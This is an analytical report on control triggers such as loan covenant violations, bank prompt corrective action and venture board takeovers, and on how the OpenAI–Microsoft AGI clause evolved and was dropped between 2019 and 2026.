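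In *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated this work with different interval widths, ways of calculating the distance and statistical tests. The result generally held, although it was sensitive to interval width, and it also appeared in data from 2000 to 2019. But they found no support for the result in the most common financial covenant, which limits debt relative to EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization).

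This exception may come from the data. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* uses the ratios and thresholds that companies themselves disclosed to the US securities regulator between 2000 and 2016, which cover about 18,000 quarterly covenant tests. The interval just inside the threshold contains 30.0% of observations, and the one just outside contains 0.6%. The bunching is also clear for debt-to-EBITDA covenants alone. When the study calculates distances to the threshold from commercial databases, as most earlier researchers did, the bunching disappears.

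Only about one in ten company-quarters in the wider data includes such a disclosure, and the companies that disclose are larger and riskier than the rest. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to all borrowers, but a fiftyfold difference between neighbouring intervals is hard to explain without some deliberate avoidance of the trigger.

### How measurement errors hide or create bunching

Loan databases contain errors because each loan contract has its own definitions. In *Covenant Violations and Dynamic Loan Contracting* (2013), Freudenberg, Imbierowicz and colleagues read 3,813 loan contracts and found about 80 different descriptions of covenants. They also found that thresholds often rise or fall over the life of a loan, while the Dealscan database records only one threshold.

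*Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* shows how much each problem matters by replacing the disclosed figures one at a time.

| Source of the ratio | Source of the threshold | Share of tests that look like violations |
|---|---|---|
| Company's disclosure | Company's disclosure | 1.1% |
| Company's disclosure | Loan database | 6.5% |
| Standard formula | Company's disclosure | 16.8% |
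| Standard formula | Loan database | 19.5% |

Almost 96% of the violations that researchers would infer from the databases never happened. Even the current ratio produces false violations, although Chava and Roberts chose it partly for its standard definition. Suppose a company has $90 million in short-term assets, $100 million in short-term liabilities and an unused credit line of $30 million. The standard formula gives a ratio of 0.9, which would breach a minimum of 1.0. But many contracts count the unused credit line as an asset, which raises the ratio to 1.2. This difference explains more than 95% of the false current-ratio violations in the study.

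Random measurement errors hide bunching. A company whose true ratio is 3.95 may appear at 3.6 or 4.3, so a sharp cluster at the limit spreads out and looks smooth. Systematic errors can make companies appear to bunch at the limit when they don't. If companies naturally gather around 3.5 and the standard formula makes every ratio 0.4 too high, they will appear to gather around 3.9, right next to the limit, although none of them has adjusted its figures.

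### Four ways to stay inside the limit

The company in this report's opening example owed $210 million and earned $50 million, so its ratio of debt to earnings was 4.2, above its limit of 4. It could have avoided the breach in several ways.

| Response | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Repays $12 million with money meant for a new factory | 198 / 50 = 3.96 |
| Changed accounting | Reports $3 million of next year's profit early | 210 / 53 = 3.96 |
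| Changed definition | Gets $3 million of restructuring costs excluded from earnings | 210 / 53 = 3.96 |
| Renegotiation | Persuades the bank to raise the limit to 4.5 | Ratio still 4.2 |

A count of companies near the limit can't show whether a company repaid debt, changed its accounting or changed the definition, because all three put it just inside the limit. But if renegotiation sets a new limit well above the company's current ratio, the company moves from just outside the limit to well inside it. A shortage of companies just outside the limit, with no matching excess just inside, therefore points to renegotiation.

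Companies near a covenant threshold can make real improvements to their figures by cutting spending and debt. Teoh (2022), in *Anticipating binding constraints*, searched transcripts of companies' earnings calls for concerns about future covenant violations. Companies that expressed these concerns were more likely to violate a covenant in the next quarter, and they cut investment, borrowing and payouts to shareholders. Adler (2021), in *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment*, estimates that when earnings fall by 25%, the median listed US company cuts investment by 15% because it is closer to its threshold. The electronics company Vishay said in its 2010 annual report that it could defer capital spending to stay in compliance.

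A company close to breaching a debt covenant may repay debt instead of building a factory. That makes its lender safer, which is the covenant's purpose, but the factory may have been worth building. Managers can also raise this year's earnings by cutting research or by offering discounts that bring forward next year's sales, which accountants call real earnings management. The cash is real, so the harm may become visible only when later results disappoint. Managers may accept that harm because a breach is costly too. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance*, Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva (2022) compared violators with companies at similar risk that had avoided a violation, and concluded that violations are costly for shareholders, contrary to what Nini and colleagues found.

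**Accounting changes** can raise profit without bringing in cash. The gap between profit and cash flow consists of accruals, such as a sale that the customer hasn't paid for yet. Researchers estimate the accruals that a company's sales and cash flow would normally produce, and treat unusually high accruals as a sign of manipulation.

Amy Sweeney (1994) tested whether companies that defaulted had switched to more generous accounting methods in the preceding five years more often than similar companies that didn't. She found that the defaulting companies' managers tended to make choices that raised reported income. *Debt covenant violation and manipulation of accruals* (DeFond and Jiambalvo, 1994) also studied companies in default. *Accounting choice in troubled companies* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, 1994) describes those results as mixed.

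DeAngelo and colleagues' own study found little evidence that covenants lead managers to inflate earnings. It covered 76 troubled companies on the New York Stock Exchange that cut their dividends in the early 1980s. Covenants forced 29 of them to do so, while most of the other 47 were far from any such limit. If covenants lead managers to inflate earnings, the 29 should have had higher accruals in the years before the cut, but there was a marginal difference of this kind in only one of the ten preceding years. In the year of the cut, accruals across the whole sample averaged −19.9% of shareholders' equity. Many managers seem to have been writing off losses, and 87% of the companies were in negotiations, for example with lenders or unions, in which poor results could help them win concessions.

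DeAngelo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing companies with repeated losses makes low accruals more likely from the start. A more serious limitation of all three studies is that they look at companies that ended up in breach or at a limit, so they miss managers whose adjustments worked. Evidence of bunching is useful because it includes those managers.

Most companies that breach a debt contract may not have manipulated their figures first. A study by Messod Beneish and two colleagues, reported in Computerwoche, examined 462 companies that violated their debt contracts between 1983 and 1997. At 57% of them, managers had neither inflated earnings nor traded on inside information beforehand. At most of the others, managers increased reported earnings and traded their own company's shares well before the default, which suggests that some were trying to protect the share price as much as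 to comply with the covenant.

**Changed definitions** are harder to judge, because a borrower and its lender normally negotiate them together. The restaurant company Ruby Tuesday warned investors that its debt-to-EBITDA figure "may not be comparable to similarly titled measures of other companies". Contracts commonly let the borrower leave out non-cash expenses, such as paying staff in shares. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* finds that adjusting for this one item removes 20% to 30% of the error in researchers' estimates.

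Such adjustments can improve the trigger. *Direct Evidence on the Informational Properties of Earnings in Loan Contracts* finds that the earnings figures companies use for their covenants predict future cash flow much better than earnings under standard accounting rules. That should help a lender judge whether it will be repaid. The study also finds that these figures don't recognise losses faster than gains, although we might expect a cautious lender to insist that they do.

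The risk is greater if the contract lets the borrower decide what counts as earnings. A one-off restructuring cost is a reasonable exclusion, but a company that has "one-off" costs every year is excluding an ordinary expense. If the contract also lets the company add expected savings, it can raise its earnings figure through optimistic forecasts. To tell a useful definition from an abused one, a researcher would check whether exclusions grow as the company nears the limit, whether the excluded costs recur and whether the company makes the savings it expected.

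**Renegotiation before a breach** is recorded in the contract but doesn't always appear in the data. Michael Roberts found that borrowers and lenders renegotiated 73% of loans at least once before maturity, and that about half of these renegotiations changed covenants. Stice (2018), in *The market response to implied debt covenant violations*, points out that companies often get a waiver or a new contract before the regulator requires them to disclose a violation. Some of the companies missing from the data just outside the threshold may therefore have breached it and settled privately.

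One test is to apply last quarter's threshold to this quarter's ratio. If a company would have failed under the old threshold but passes under the new one, the change probably prevented a violation. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* finds moderate evidence that threshold changes prevent violations in this way.

Changing the accounting undermines the trigger most, because it hides the company's trouble from the lender. Changing a definition undermines it only if the lender didn't understand what it was agreeing to or gave the borrower too much discretion. In a renegotiation, the lender knows about the problem and can ask for something in return, so it is already using much of the influence the trigger was meant to give it. That reasoning fails when the trigger is meant to protect people outside the talks, as when an AI developer rewrites its own capability threshold.

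### What bunching does to the comparison across the threshold

Suppose two companies are both heading for a debt ratio of 4.05, just over their limit of 4. One has spare cash and repays enough debt to reach 3.95, while the other has none and breaches. If the second company then invests less, its lack of cash may be the reason, but a researcher who assumes the two companies were alike will attribute the drop to the lender. If the first company cut its investment to stay within the limit, the comparison will instead understate the lender's effect.

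*Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* repeats Chava and Roberts's analysis with disclosed figures. After a violation, investment is 0.7 points lower across all companies, but only 0.2 points lower among those whose ratio is within 100% of the threshold, and 0.1 points higher among those within 50%. Neither of the narrower estimates is distinguishable from zero. If the transfer of control caused the drop, the drop should remain among companies near the threshold. The study concludes that the link between violations and lower investment is real but that this method can't show that one causes the other.

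This is a serious challenge to the best-known result about creditor control, though it doesn't show that lenders have no effect. Only about 1% of the disclosed tests are violations, so the narrow comparisons include few of them and could easily miss a sizeable drop in investment. Chava and Roberts reply that bunching doesn't definitively prove manipulation, and that if companies cut investment to avoid a breach, control rights evidently matter. But that would be an effect of the threat of losing control, and their original claim was about what happens after lenders gain it.

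Some of the other evidence depends less on this comparison. Nini and colleagues found that dismissals of chief executives rise in the quarter of a violation, after a year of worsening results. That finding doesn't depend on companies on either side of a threshold being alike.

### How contracts guard against manipulation

A contract can freeze the accounting rules, so that the borrower keeps calculating its ratio by the methods in force when it signed. *The importance of accounting changes in debt contracts* (Beatty, Ramesh and Weber, 2002) found that lenders charged 0.84 percentage points less interest when the covenant calculation excluded voluntary accounting changes, or about $1.8 million a year on a loan of $210 million. Freezing the rules also protects a borrower from breaching a covenant because accounting standards have changed. But the borrower may have to keep a second set of calculations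 for its lender, which move further from its published accounts as the rules change. It also gets no credit in the ratio for switching to a method that describes the business better.

Audits make it harder to invent sales or hide costs, but they take time and money. Auditors of US companies examine the annual accounts in full but only review the quarterly ones, while most covenants apply every quarter. An auditor can confirm that the company followed the contract's definition of earnings, but that is little help if the definition is too generous.

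Using several metrics makes manipulation harder because a trick that improves one may not improve another. Reporting a sale early, for example, raises earnings but not cash. Freudenberg and colleagues found that after a violation, a borrower's next loan had tighter covenants and more of them, especially ones based on profitability. The typical new loan came about three years after the violation, by which time the borrower's estimated default risk had fallen back to that of similar companies, so the lenders seem to have been reacting to the violation itself. Using more metrics also produces more false alarms. If three unrelated tests each wrongly flag 10% of healthy companies, together they flag 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

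Lenders can also change the safety margin. A lender that expects borrowers to overstate their earnings by 5% could set the limit at 3.8 instead of 4.0, but it would then catch some borrowers who report honestly. A looser limit, like those that Griffin and colleagues found in recent US loans, leaves fewer healthy companies close enough to the limit to be tempted to overstate, but lenders then find out later, or not at all, that a borrower is in trouble.

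## How well the party that takes over performs

Even when a trigger works as intended, the party that takes control may decide badly because it has interests of its own or knows too little about the business. Banks, venture investors and government supervisors have taken control often enough to provide evidence of how well they perform.

### Banks in trouble

In 2006, a group of banks gave the US company Lifetime Brands a credit line that would run until April 2011. The line would end automatically if the company filed for bankruptcy, but if it breached a covenant, lenders who had provided at least 51% of the money could choose whether to end it. The banks relaxed the covenants twice in 2008 because they expected sales to fall. Lifetime Brands still breached one that December. The banks relaxed the terms again, but this time they also reduced the amount the company could borrow.

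In *The Loan Covenant Channel*, Chodorow-Reich and Falato (2020) use this contract to show how much discretion a breach gives lenders, then examine whether a bank's own finances affect how it uses that discretion. Their data are confidential records in which US regulators track whether large shared loans comply with their covenants. These records avoid many of the errors in commercial databases and include breaches that lenders waived before the borrower had to disclose them. About a quarter of the loans breached a covenant in a typical year before the financial crisis, and about a third in both 2008 and 2009. Lenders waived roughly two thirds of these breaches within the year.

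Chodorow-Reich and Falato measured a bank's health by combining three signs of exposure to the crisis: how many of its loans involved Lehman Brothers (the investment bank that collapsed in 2008), how closely its share price followed the price of mortgage securities, and its trading revenue. These have little to do with the bank's borrowers. Borrowers from healthier and weaker banks had similar debts and risk ratings and breached covenants about equally often. So if weaker banks treated violators more harshly, the likely reason is the banks' own troubles.

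| Health of the lead bank | Loans cut or ended, no breach | Loans cut or ended, breach | Average change in loan size after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthiest quarter | 31.6% | 36.9% | −6.5% |
| Second quarter | 32.9% | 40.5% | −7.4% |
| Third quarter | 28.2% | 43.5% | −13.1% |
| Least healthy quarter | 32.0% | 50.6% | −15.6% |

Without a breach, weak banks cut loans about as often as healthy ones. Lenders had little freedom to cut, because around 90% of the loans had at least a year left to run and the contracts didn't let lenders back out early. A breach let them cut, and weak banks did so much more often than healthy ones. Weak banks were also much less likely to grant a waiver.

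Other tests support the result. After adjusting for the borrower's size, debt and risk rating, a breach raised the chance of a cut by about 23 percentage points more at the least healthy bank than at the healthiest. The estimate is almost the same for the 780 loans closest to their thresholds, and similar when Chodorow-Reich and Falato use how strict the bank's supervisor was when the bank made the loan, which affected the likelihood of a later breach. When a lead bank was in poor health, its share of the loan fell after a breach. A weak borrower would have worried every bank in the group, so this suggests that the lead bank's own finances were part of the reason for the drop.

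After a breach, investment was also lower at companies with the least healthy lender than at those with the healthiest, and employment growth was about 16 percentage points lower. A breach had no detectable effect on either at companies with the healthiest lender. The average effects of breaches in earlier studies may therefore combine large credit cuts by some lenders with almost none by others.

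Chodorow-Reich and Falato concede that violators with weak banks may have been riskier in ways the data don't show. They estimate that, if the effect is causal, banks in poor health used breaches to cut total lending in this market by about 5% in 2008 and again in 2009. Lenders therefore gained control through covenants most often in the years when many of them were least fit to use it.

### Lenders who can insure themselves

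A bank can also buy a *credit default swap*, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. If it buys enough of this protection, it may gain more from a default than from a rescue. Economists call such a lender an "empty creditor" because it still has control rights but no longer bears the loss. But the protection could also make borrowers less likely to threaten default to get better terms, because they know the bank can afford to refuse. The bank may then have less to correct when it gains control.

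*Credit Default Swaps and Lender Incentives in Bank Debt Renegotiations* (Chakraborty, Chava and Ganduri, 2023) compared these possibilities in a sample of 710 companies that violated a net worth or current ratio covenant between 1996 and 2020. Swaps traded on the debt of 53 of them. At companies without swaps, quarterly investment fell by 0.7 to 1.1 points of capital after a violation, in line with Chava and Roberts's original result. Investment didn't fall at companies with swaps, and in the most demanding comparison it rose by 1.2 points. Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that violators with traded swaps were less likely to default, but their main estimates show no clear difference in default risk.

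This is some evidence against the empty-creditor fear, but it is weaker than the evidence on bank health. Companies with traded swaps were far larger than the rest, so they may have had more bargaining power. Chakraborty and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the same borrower and lender before and after trading began, and by comparing how one lender treated different companies in the same year. But they know only that swaps existed, not whether a given bank had bought any. They also infer violations from a loan database, and *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* found that most violations inferred this way never happened.

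By contrast, Chakraborty and colleagues cite research on bonds which found that companies had more trouble renegotiating, and went bankrupt more often, once swaps were trading. They suggest that banks behave better because they expect to deal with the same borrowers and fellow lenders again, and would lose business if they became known for forcing companies into default. Bondholders often buy their bonds from other investors and may never deal with the company again.

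### Directors appointed by investors

Investors who control a start-up's board can hire and fire its managers directly, which lenders can't do. Michael Ewens and Matt Marx studied how well this works in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018). Start-ups that replaced a founder did worse than others on average, but investors are more likely to step in when a company is already struggling. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which affect how easily a start-up can hire an outside executive. With this adjustment, they found that replacing the founder improved the company's performance.

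The board of the translation software company Trados had a conflict of interest, but it hired a better manager. Venture capital firms had bought preferred shares in the company and appointed several of its directors. In April 2004 the board dismissed the chief executive, who was not a founder, after he had repeatedly missed his budgets. The company lost $1 million that quarter. A new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, arrived in August and arranged a $4 million loan. In the last quarter of the year, Trados had record revenue and a record profit of $1.1 million. Shortly before Campbell started, the board had turned down a $40 million offer from a competitor, SDL. A year later it sold the company to SDL for $60 million.

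Common shareholders, who included a founder and Microsoft, received nothing for their shares. The preferred shareholders had a right to the first $57.9 million from a sale, which would have left $2.1 million for the common shareholders. But the board had promised managers a bonus for selling the company, even at a price that left the common shareholders with nothing. The managers and other staff received $7.8 million, and the preferred shareholders received the other $52.2 million.

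A common shareholder sued the directors in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013). The judge, Laster, used an example from two law professors, Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried, to explain why investors may want to sell too soon. In the example, a start-up's preferred shares have a right to the first $50 million, and in a year the company is equally likely to be worth $90 million or nothing.

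| | Preferred shares | Common shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now for $45 million | $45 million | $0 | $45 million |
| Wait a year, on average | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million |

In this example the sale moves $20 million from one group to the other without reducing the total value. But the preferred shareholders would also prefer a sale at $30 million to waiting, and that sale would reduce the total value by $15 million.

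Venture capitalists also have limited time, and a profitable but slow-growing company takes up attention that they could give to one with a chance of enormous returns. Sameer Gandhi, a Trados director from the venture firm Sequoia, told his partners that he was "not spending a lot of time on this investment". Campbell presented a plan for Trados to continue on its own, but he recalled that the discussion lasted 15 minutes, and none of the investors wanted to fund it.

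Laster found that six of the seven directors had a conflict of interest. Three represented venture capital firms, two were managers who gained personally from the sale, and the sixth was an outsider who owned preferred shares and had long-standing business ties to Sequoia. Ewens and Malenko found that such ties to investors are not unusual among supposedly independent directors.

The directors therefore had to prove the sale was fair. Laster decided they had not followed a fair process, but they still won because he concluded that the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale. Trados was growing, but so was the amount it owed the preferred shareholders, because unpaid dividends on at least some of their shares built up at 8% a year.

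The ruling also limits how a recipient may use control. On Laster's reading of Delaware law, directors must respect the preferred shareholders' contractual rights but otherwise use their discretion for the common shareholders, whoever appointed them. He rejected some scholars' argument that directors' duties should move with control, which would have let a board elected by preferred shareholders favour those shareholders. A lender that gains control after a covenant violation has no comparable duty to the borrower's shareholders.

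This protection is slow, however, as the sale closed in July 2005 and the ruling came in August 2013. One lawsuit also can't show how often investors sell too early, and Laster's valuation suggests that these investors may have made the right decision despite their conflict of interest.

### Bank supervisors and the rules of 1991

Bank supervisors are public officials who neither own part of the bank nor lend to it, so they don't have the conflicts of interest that lenders and investors do. Critics usually complain that they wait too long to act. *Forbearance*, a supervisor's decision to leave alone a bank that has failed its requirements, is a form of waiver.

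Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and its assets are worth only $95 million. If the supervisor closes the bank now, the government's deposit insurance fund loses $5 million. If she waits, the assets have an equal chance of recovering to $105 million or falling to $75 million. Waiting costs the fund $12.5 million on average, but it gives her an even chance of avoiding a public failure. The bank's owners also want her to wait, because they get nothing if the bank closes now and would have $5 million if the assets recover.

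The banking crisis of the 1980s cost the insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is roughly what a bank's assets are worth minus what it owes, so it shows how large a loss the bank can absorb. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, neither the bank's capital nor the underlying problem improved.

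GAO judged that supervisors could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest powers, although supervisors may have saved those powers for banks that could still recover. GAO recommended "tripwires" that would require supervisors to act promptly when a bank met specified conditions.

Later in 1991, Congress adopted a version of this idea called *prompt corrective action*, which sorts banks into five categories by capital. The U.S. Code (2020) defines most of the categories in words. For example, a bank is undercapitalized if it fails to meet the required minimum on any relevant measure. Supervisors set most of the numerical thresholds, and the table shows those for the simplest measure, capital as a share of total assets.

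| Category | Capital | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and get approval for acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The supervisor must take further steps, such as ordering a sale of shares or a merger, or removing directors and managers |
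| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | The supervisor must normally close the bank within 90 days |

Closing a bank usually means *receivership*, in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes control, sells what it can and pays insured depositors. The supervisor can choose a different course during the 90 days if it explains in writing why that would better protect the insurance fund and the FDIC agrees. It must renew this decision every 90 days, and after about a year the conditions for keeping the bank open become very strict. Congress later gave credit unions a similar system, with the same 90-day limit for the weakest.

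A covenant violation lets a lender act but never requires it to. Prompt corrective action gives the supervisor some discretion at first but less as the bank weakens, so it starts as a contingent control right and ends close to a fixed rule.

### How the rules worked in practice

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reported that more than 300 banks had failed since then, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. Every bank that failed after going through the process because of falling capital caused the fund a loss. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those at failed banks that had not gone through it.

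GAO mainly blamed the trigger. A bank's loans, earnings or management usually deteriorate before its capital does, because the bank reports a loss only when it recognises that borrowers won't repay. By the time capital falls below the minimum, the bank may be beyond saving. GAO found that measures of earnings and liquidity also helped predict failure, and recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers. Bankers had long complained that supervisors cared too much about capital, so they welcomed the criticism, according to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*. This complaint gives them a reason to understate what the capital rules achieve.

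Supervisors had the power to act before a bank's capital fell, and the 1991 law has a separate part on other signs of a bank's soundness. But GAO found that supervisors did not use this power consistently. They could still wait too long before the trigger, even though the new rules limited forbearance after it.

The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the inspector general's office, judged the supervisors more favorably. It concluded that they had applied prompt corrective action appropriately, but that the limits of a capital-based test and the sudden, severe economic decline had made the rules less effective. Supervisors told GAO that the rules still helped them close banks in an orderly way and encouraged banks to raise capital.

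Losses at failed banks can't show whether the rules encouraged banks to raise capital to stay out of a lower category, because banks that did so may never have failed. Studies of covenant violations likewise miss companies that change course before a breach. Comparing failed banks also doesn't show what would have happened without the rules, since supervisors might have left some of the weakest banks open much longer. So the evidence that the triggers came late is stronger than the evidence that the rules were useless.

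Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without reaching any of the triggers. At the end of 2022 its capital was comfortably in the top category. But its long-term bonds had lost value when interest rates rose. Losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as its total equity, and accounting rules let the bank leave these losses out of its capital. On March 9 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the next day California's regulator closed the bank and put the FDIC in charge.

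The supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, counted 31 unresolved findings and criticised supervisors for not forcing the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. The FDIC moved much faster once it had control, and sold most of the business to another bank within about three weeks. The FDIC has staff and procedures for running a failed bank. Supervisors had the harder job of deciding when a profitable bank had become dangerous, and the rules set no deadline for that decision.

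### What makes a good recipient

A recipient needs to know the organisation before the trigger, because it may then have only weeks or days to act. Ersahin and colleagues found that companies cut their chief executives' favoured projects after a covenant violation only when the main lenders already had experience in the industry. Regular access also lets a recipient notice trouble that the trigger misses, but the case of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors shows that knowing about trouble does little good without a duty to act on it.

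Staffing matters for a similar reason. The Trados investors had the skill to find a better chief executive, but Gandhi, one of the most influential directors, had decided that the company wasn't worth much of his time. A recipient with a small staff and many other responsibilities may approve whatever management proposes, or choose the option that needs the least supervision.

It is harder to specify what stake the recipient should have in the outcome. A lender watches the borrower because it can lose money, and Dewatripont and Tirole argue that its bias towards caution can be useful. Their argument assumes the bias comes from the loan, but in 2008 much of it came from mortgage losses unrelated to the borrower. Ideally, the recipient would bear the consequences of its decision and have little exposure to trouble elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, which avoids the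 investors' conflict of interest, but a recipient with no stake may also have little reason to start a difficult dispute.

Limits on waiver are most valuable when other people bear the losses from a delay. A lender who waives a breach too easily risks its own money, so the parties can usually leave the decision to the lender. A supervisor who waits is mostly risking the insurance fund's money, so the 1991 rules require written reasons, a second agency's agreement and a new decision every 90 days. The supervisor can still grant a waiver after a false alarm, but it has to make an explicit decision to do so.

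## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended by contract on how capable that technology was. Those rights excluded *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI system that does most jobs better than people. The two companies rewrote this "AGI clause" several times and then dropped most or all of it in April 2026, before either had used it.

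The clause affected what Microsoft could license, how long it had exclusive access and how long OpenAI had to share revenue with it. It never determined who could release a model, since OpenAI could deploy its own models before AGI and could still have done so afterwards.

| Version | Trigger | Who judged it | What the trigger would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board, at least by 2023 | Microsoft would get no licence to the AGI, so the rights would stay with OpenAI |
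| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would lose some rights to OpenAI's later models |
| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | AGI, under a definition the companies did not announce | OpenAI first, then an independent panel | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and its rights to research methods |
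| April 2026 | None for payments, which end in 2030 or at a cap | Nobody | Nothing: Microsoft's exclusivity ended at once |

### A licence for everything short of AGI

OpenAI needed money for computing power in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that building a product would distract it, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the licences would fund the company's efforts to build AGI.

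The AGI clause, unlike a loan covenant, took rights away from an investor when the company did extremely well, much as investors lose rights when their preferred shares convert at a successful public offering.

The definition came from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes almost the same words from it.

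This definition is a reasonable description of an ambition but a poor trigger, because "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. A system that writes software better than any programmer but can't repair a pipe might meet the definition by one measure but not another. Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, alleged that OpenAI had already reached AGI. It quoted Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4, released in 2023, could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete)" AGI system, a description either side could have used in court.

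OpenAI stated on its website in 2023 that the six directors on its nonprofit's board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that its commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology" (Fanatical Futurist, 2023). Willison describes a broader effect, in which attaining AGI would cancel all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Under OpenAI's narrower wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to the earlier models but had none to the AGI model.

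OpenAI's board would decide whether Microsoft lost its licence, and it had a stake in the decision because OpenAI would keep whatever Microsoft lost. Microsoft also had some influence over who sat on the board. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* reports that after the directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, he and three Microsoft executives used a text message thread to vet candidates to replace them. Some of the candidates Microsoft helped to vet joined the board.

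OpenAI's founders had earlier considered something much closer to a transfer of deployment authority. TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists two emails that Altman sent to Musk in 2015. One proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The other proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The AGI clause did not require anyone else's consent to a release. It would have left OpenAI, the developer, as the only company able to deploy the most advanced system, instead of both OpenAI and Microsoft.

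### A definition in dollars

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems can generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

This definition was less vague, but it measured commercial success. A very capable system might earn little if competitors sold something similar, and a fairly ordinary one might qualify if it had enough subscribers. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* called the definition "patently ludicrous" and noted that OpenAI had never made a profit. Thurrott assumed that the $100 billion was an annual figure, but the reported wording refers to a total. A total is easier to reach, though still very far from OpenAI's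 2024 revenue of around $4 billion. The new test still required judgment because it depended on what the systems were *able* to earn, which somebody would have had to forecast and defend.

The figure makes more sense as a limit on the early investors' returns. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft set that target in planning documents from early 2023, on investments of about $13 billion. With a threshold near $100 billion, Microsoft's special rights would end at about the point where OpenAI could pay its early investors everything it had promised them. A lender's rights end in much the same way when the borrower repays the loan, and neither arrangement needs to mention intelligence.

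### An outside panel

OpenAI (2025) announced the next version on October 28, while it was converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the conversion and held a stake of roughly 27% afterward, worth about $135 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI first had to address Microsoft's concerns. One of these was presumably that OpenAI could still declare AGI on its own authority. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* describes this as an uncomfortable position for Microsoft.

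Under the new agreement, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This partly solved the problem of OpenAI judging a question in which it had a stake. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI too early, since a confirmed declaration would end its payments, and the panel could refuse to confirm it. But the announced terms gave the panel no power to declare AGI if OpenAI stayed silent, so they did not guard against a late declaration, as a safety threshold must.

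The panel was also hard to assess from outside because, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not announce its members or criteria. TechRadar asked who would choose the experts. An independent judge can't do much to fix a vague definition, and if each company picked some of the members, those members might simply have continued the argument over what AGI means.

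The October agreement also greatly reduced what depended on the answer:

| Right or payment | After verified AGI |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Continues to 2032 and includes AGI itself, with safety guardrails |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End, or end in 2030 if no panel has verified AGI by then |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | End |
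| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including exclusive sale of access to the models through its Azure cloud | End at AGI; the announcement does not specify whether a declaration is enough |

The change in the first row reverses the original bargain, because the companies excluded AGI from the licence in 2019 and included it in 2025. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which The Decoder reports it had been barred from doing until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before a declaration of AGI, the agreement limited the computing power it could use to build the models.

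On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. They did not publish the definition, so outsiders still could not tell whether it included the $100 billion figure.

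### Why the parties dropped it

Two months later, the process was gone or nearly gone. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The rate is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity immediately.

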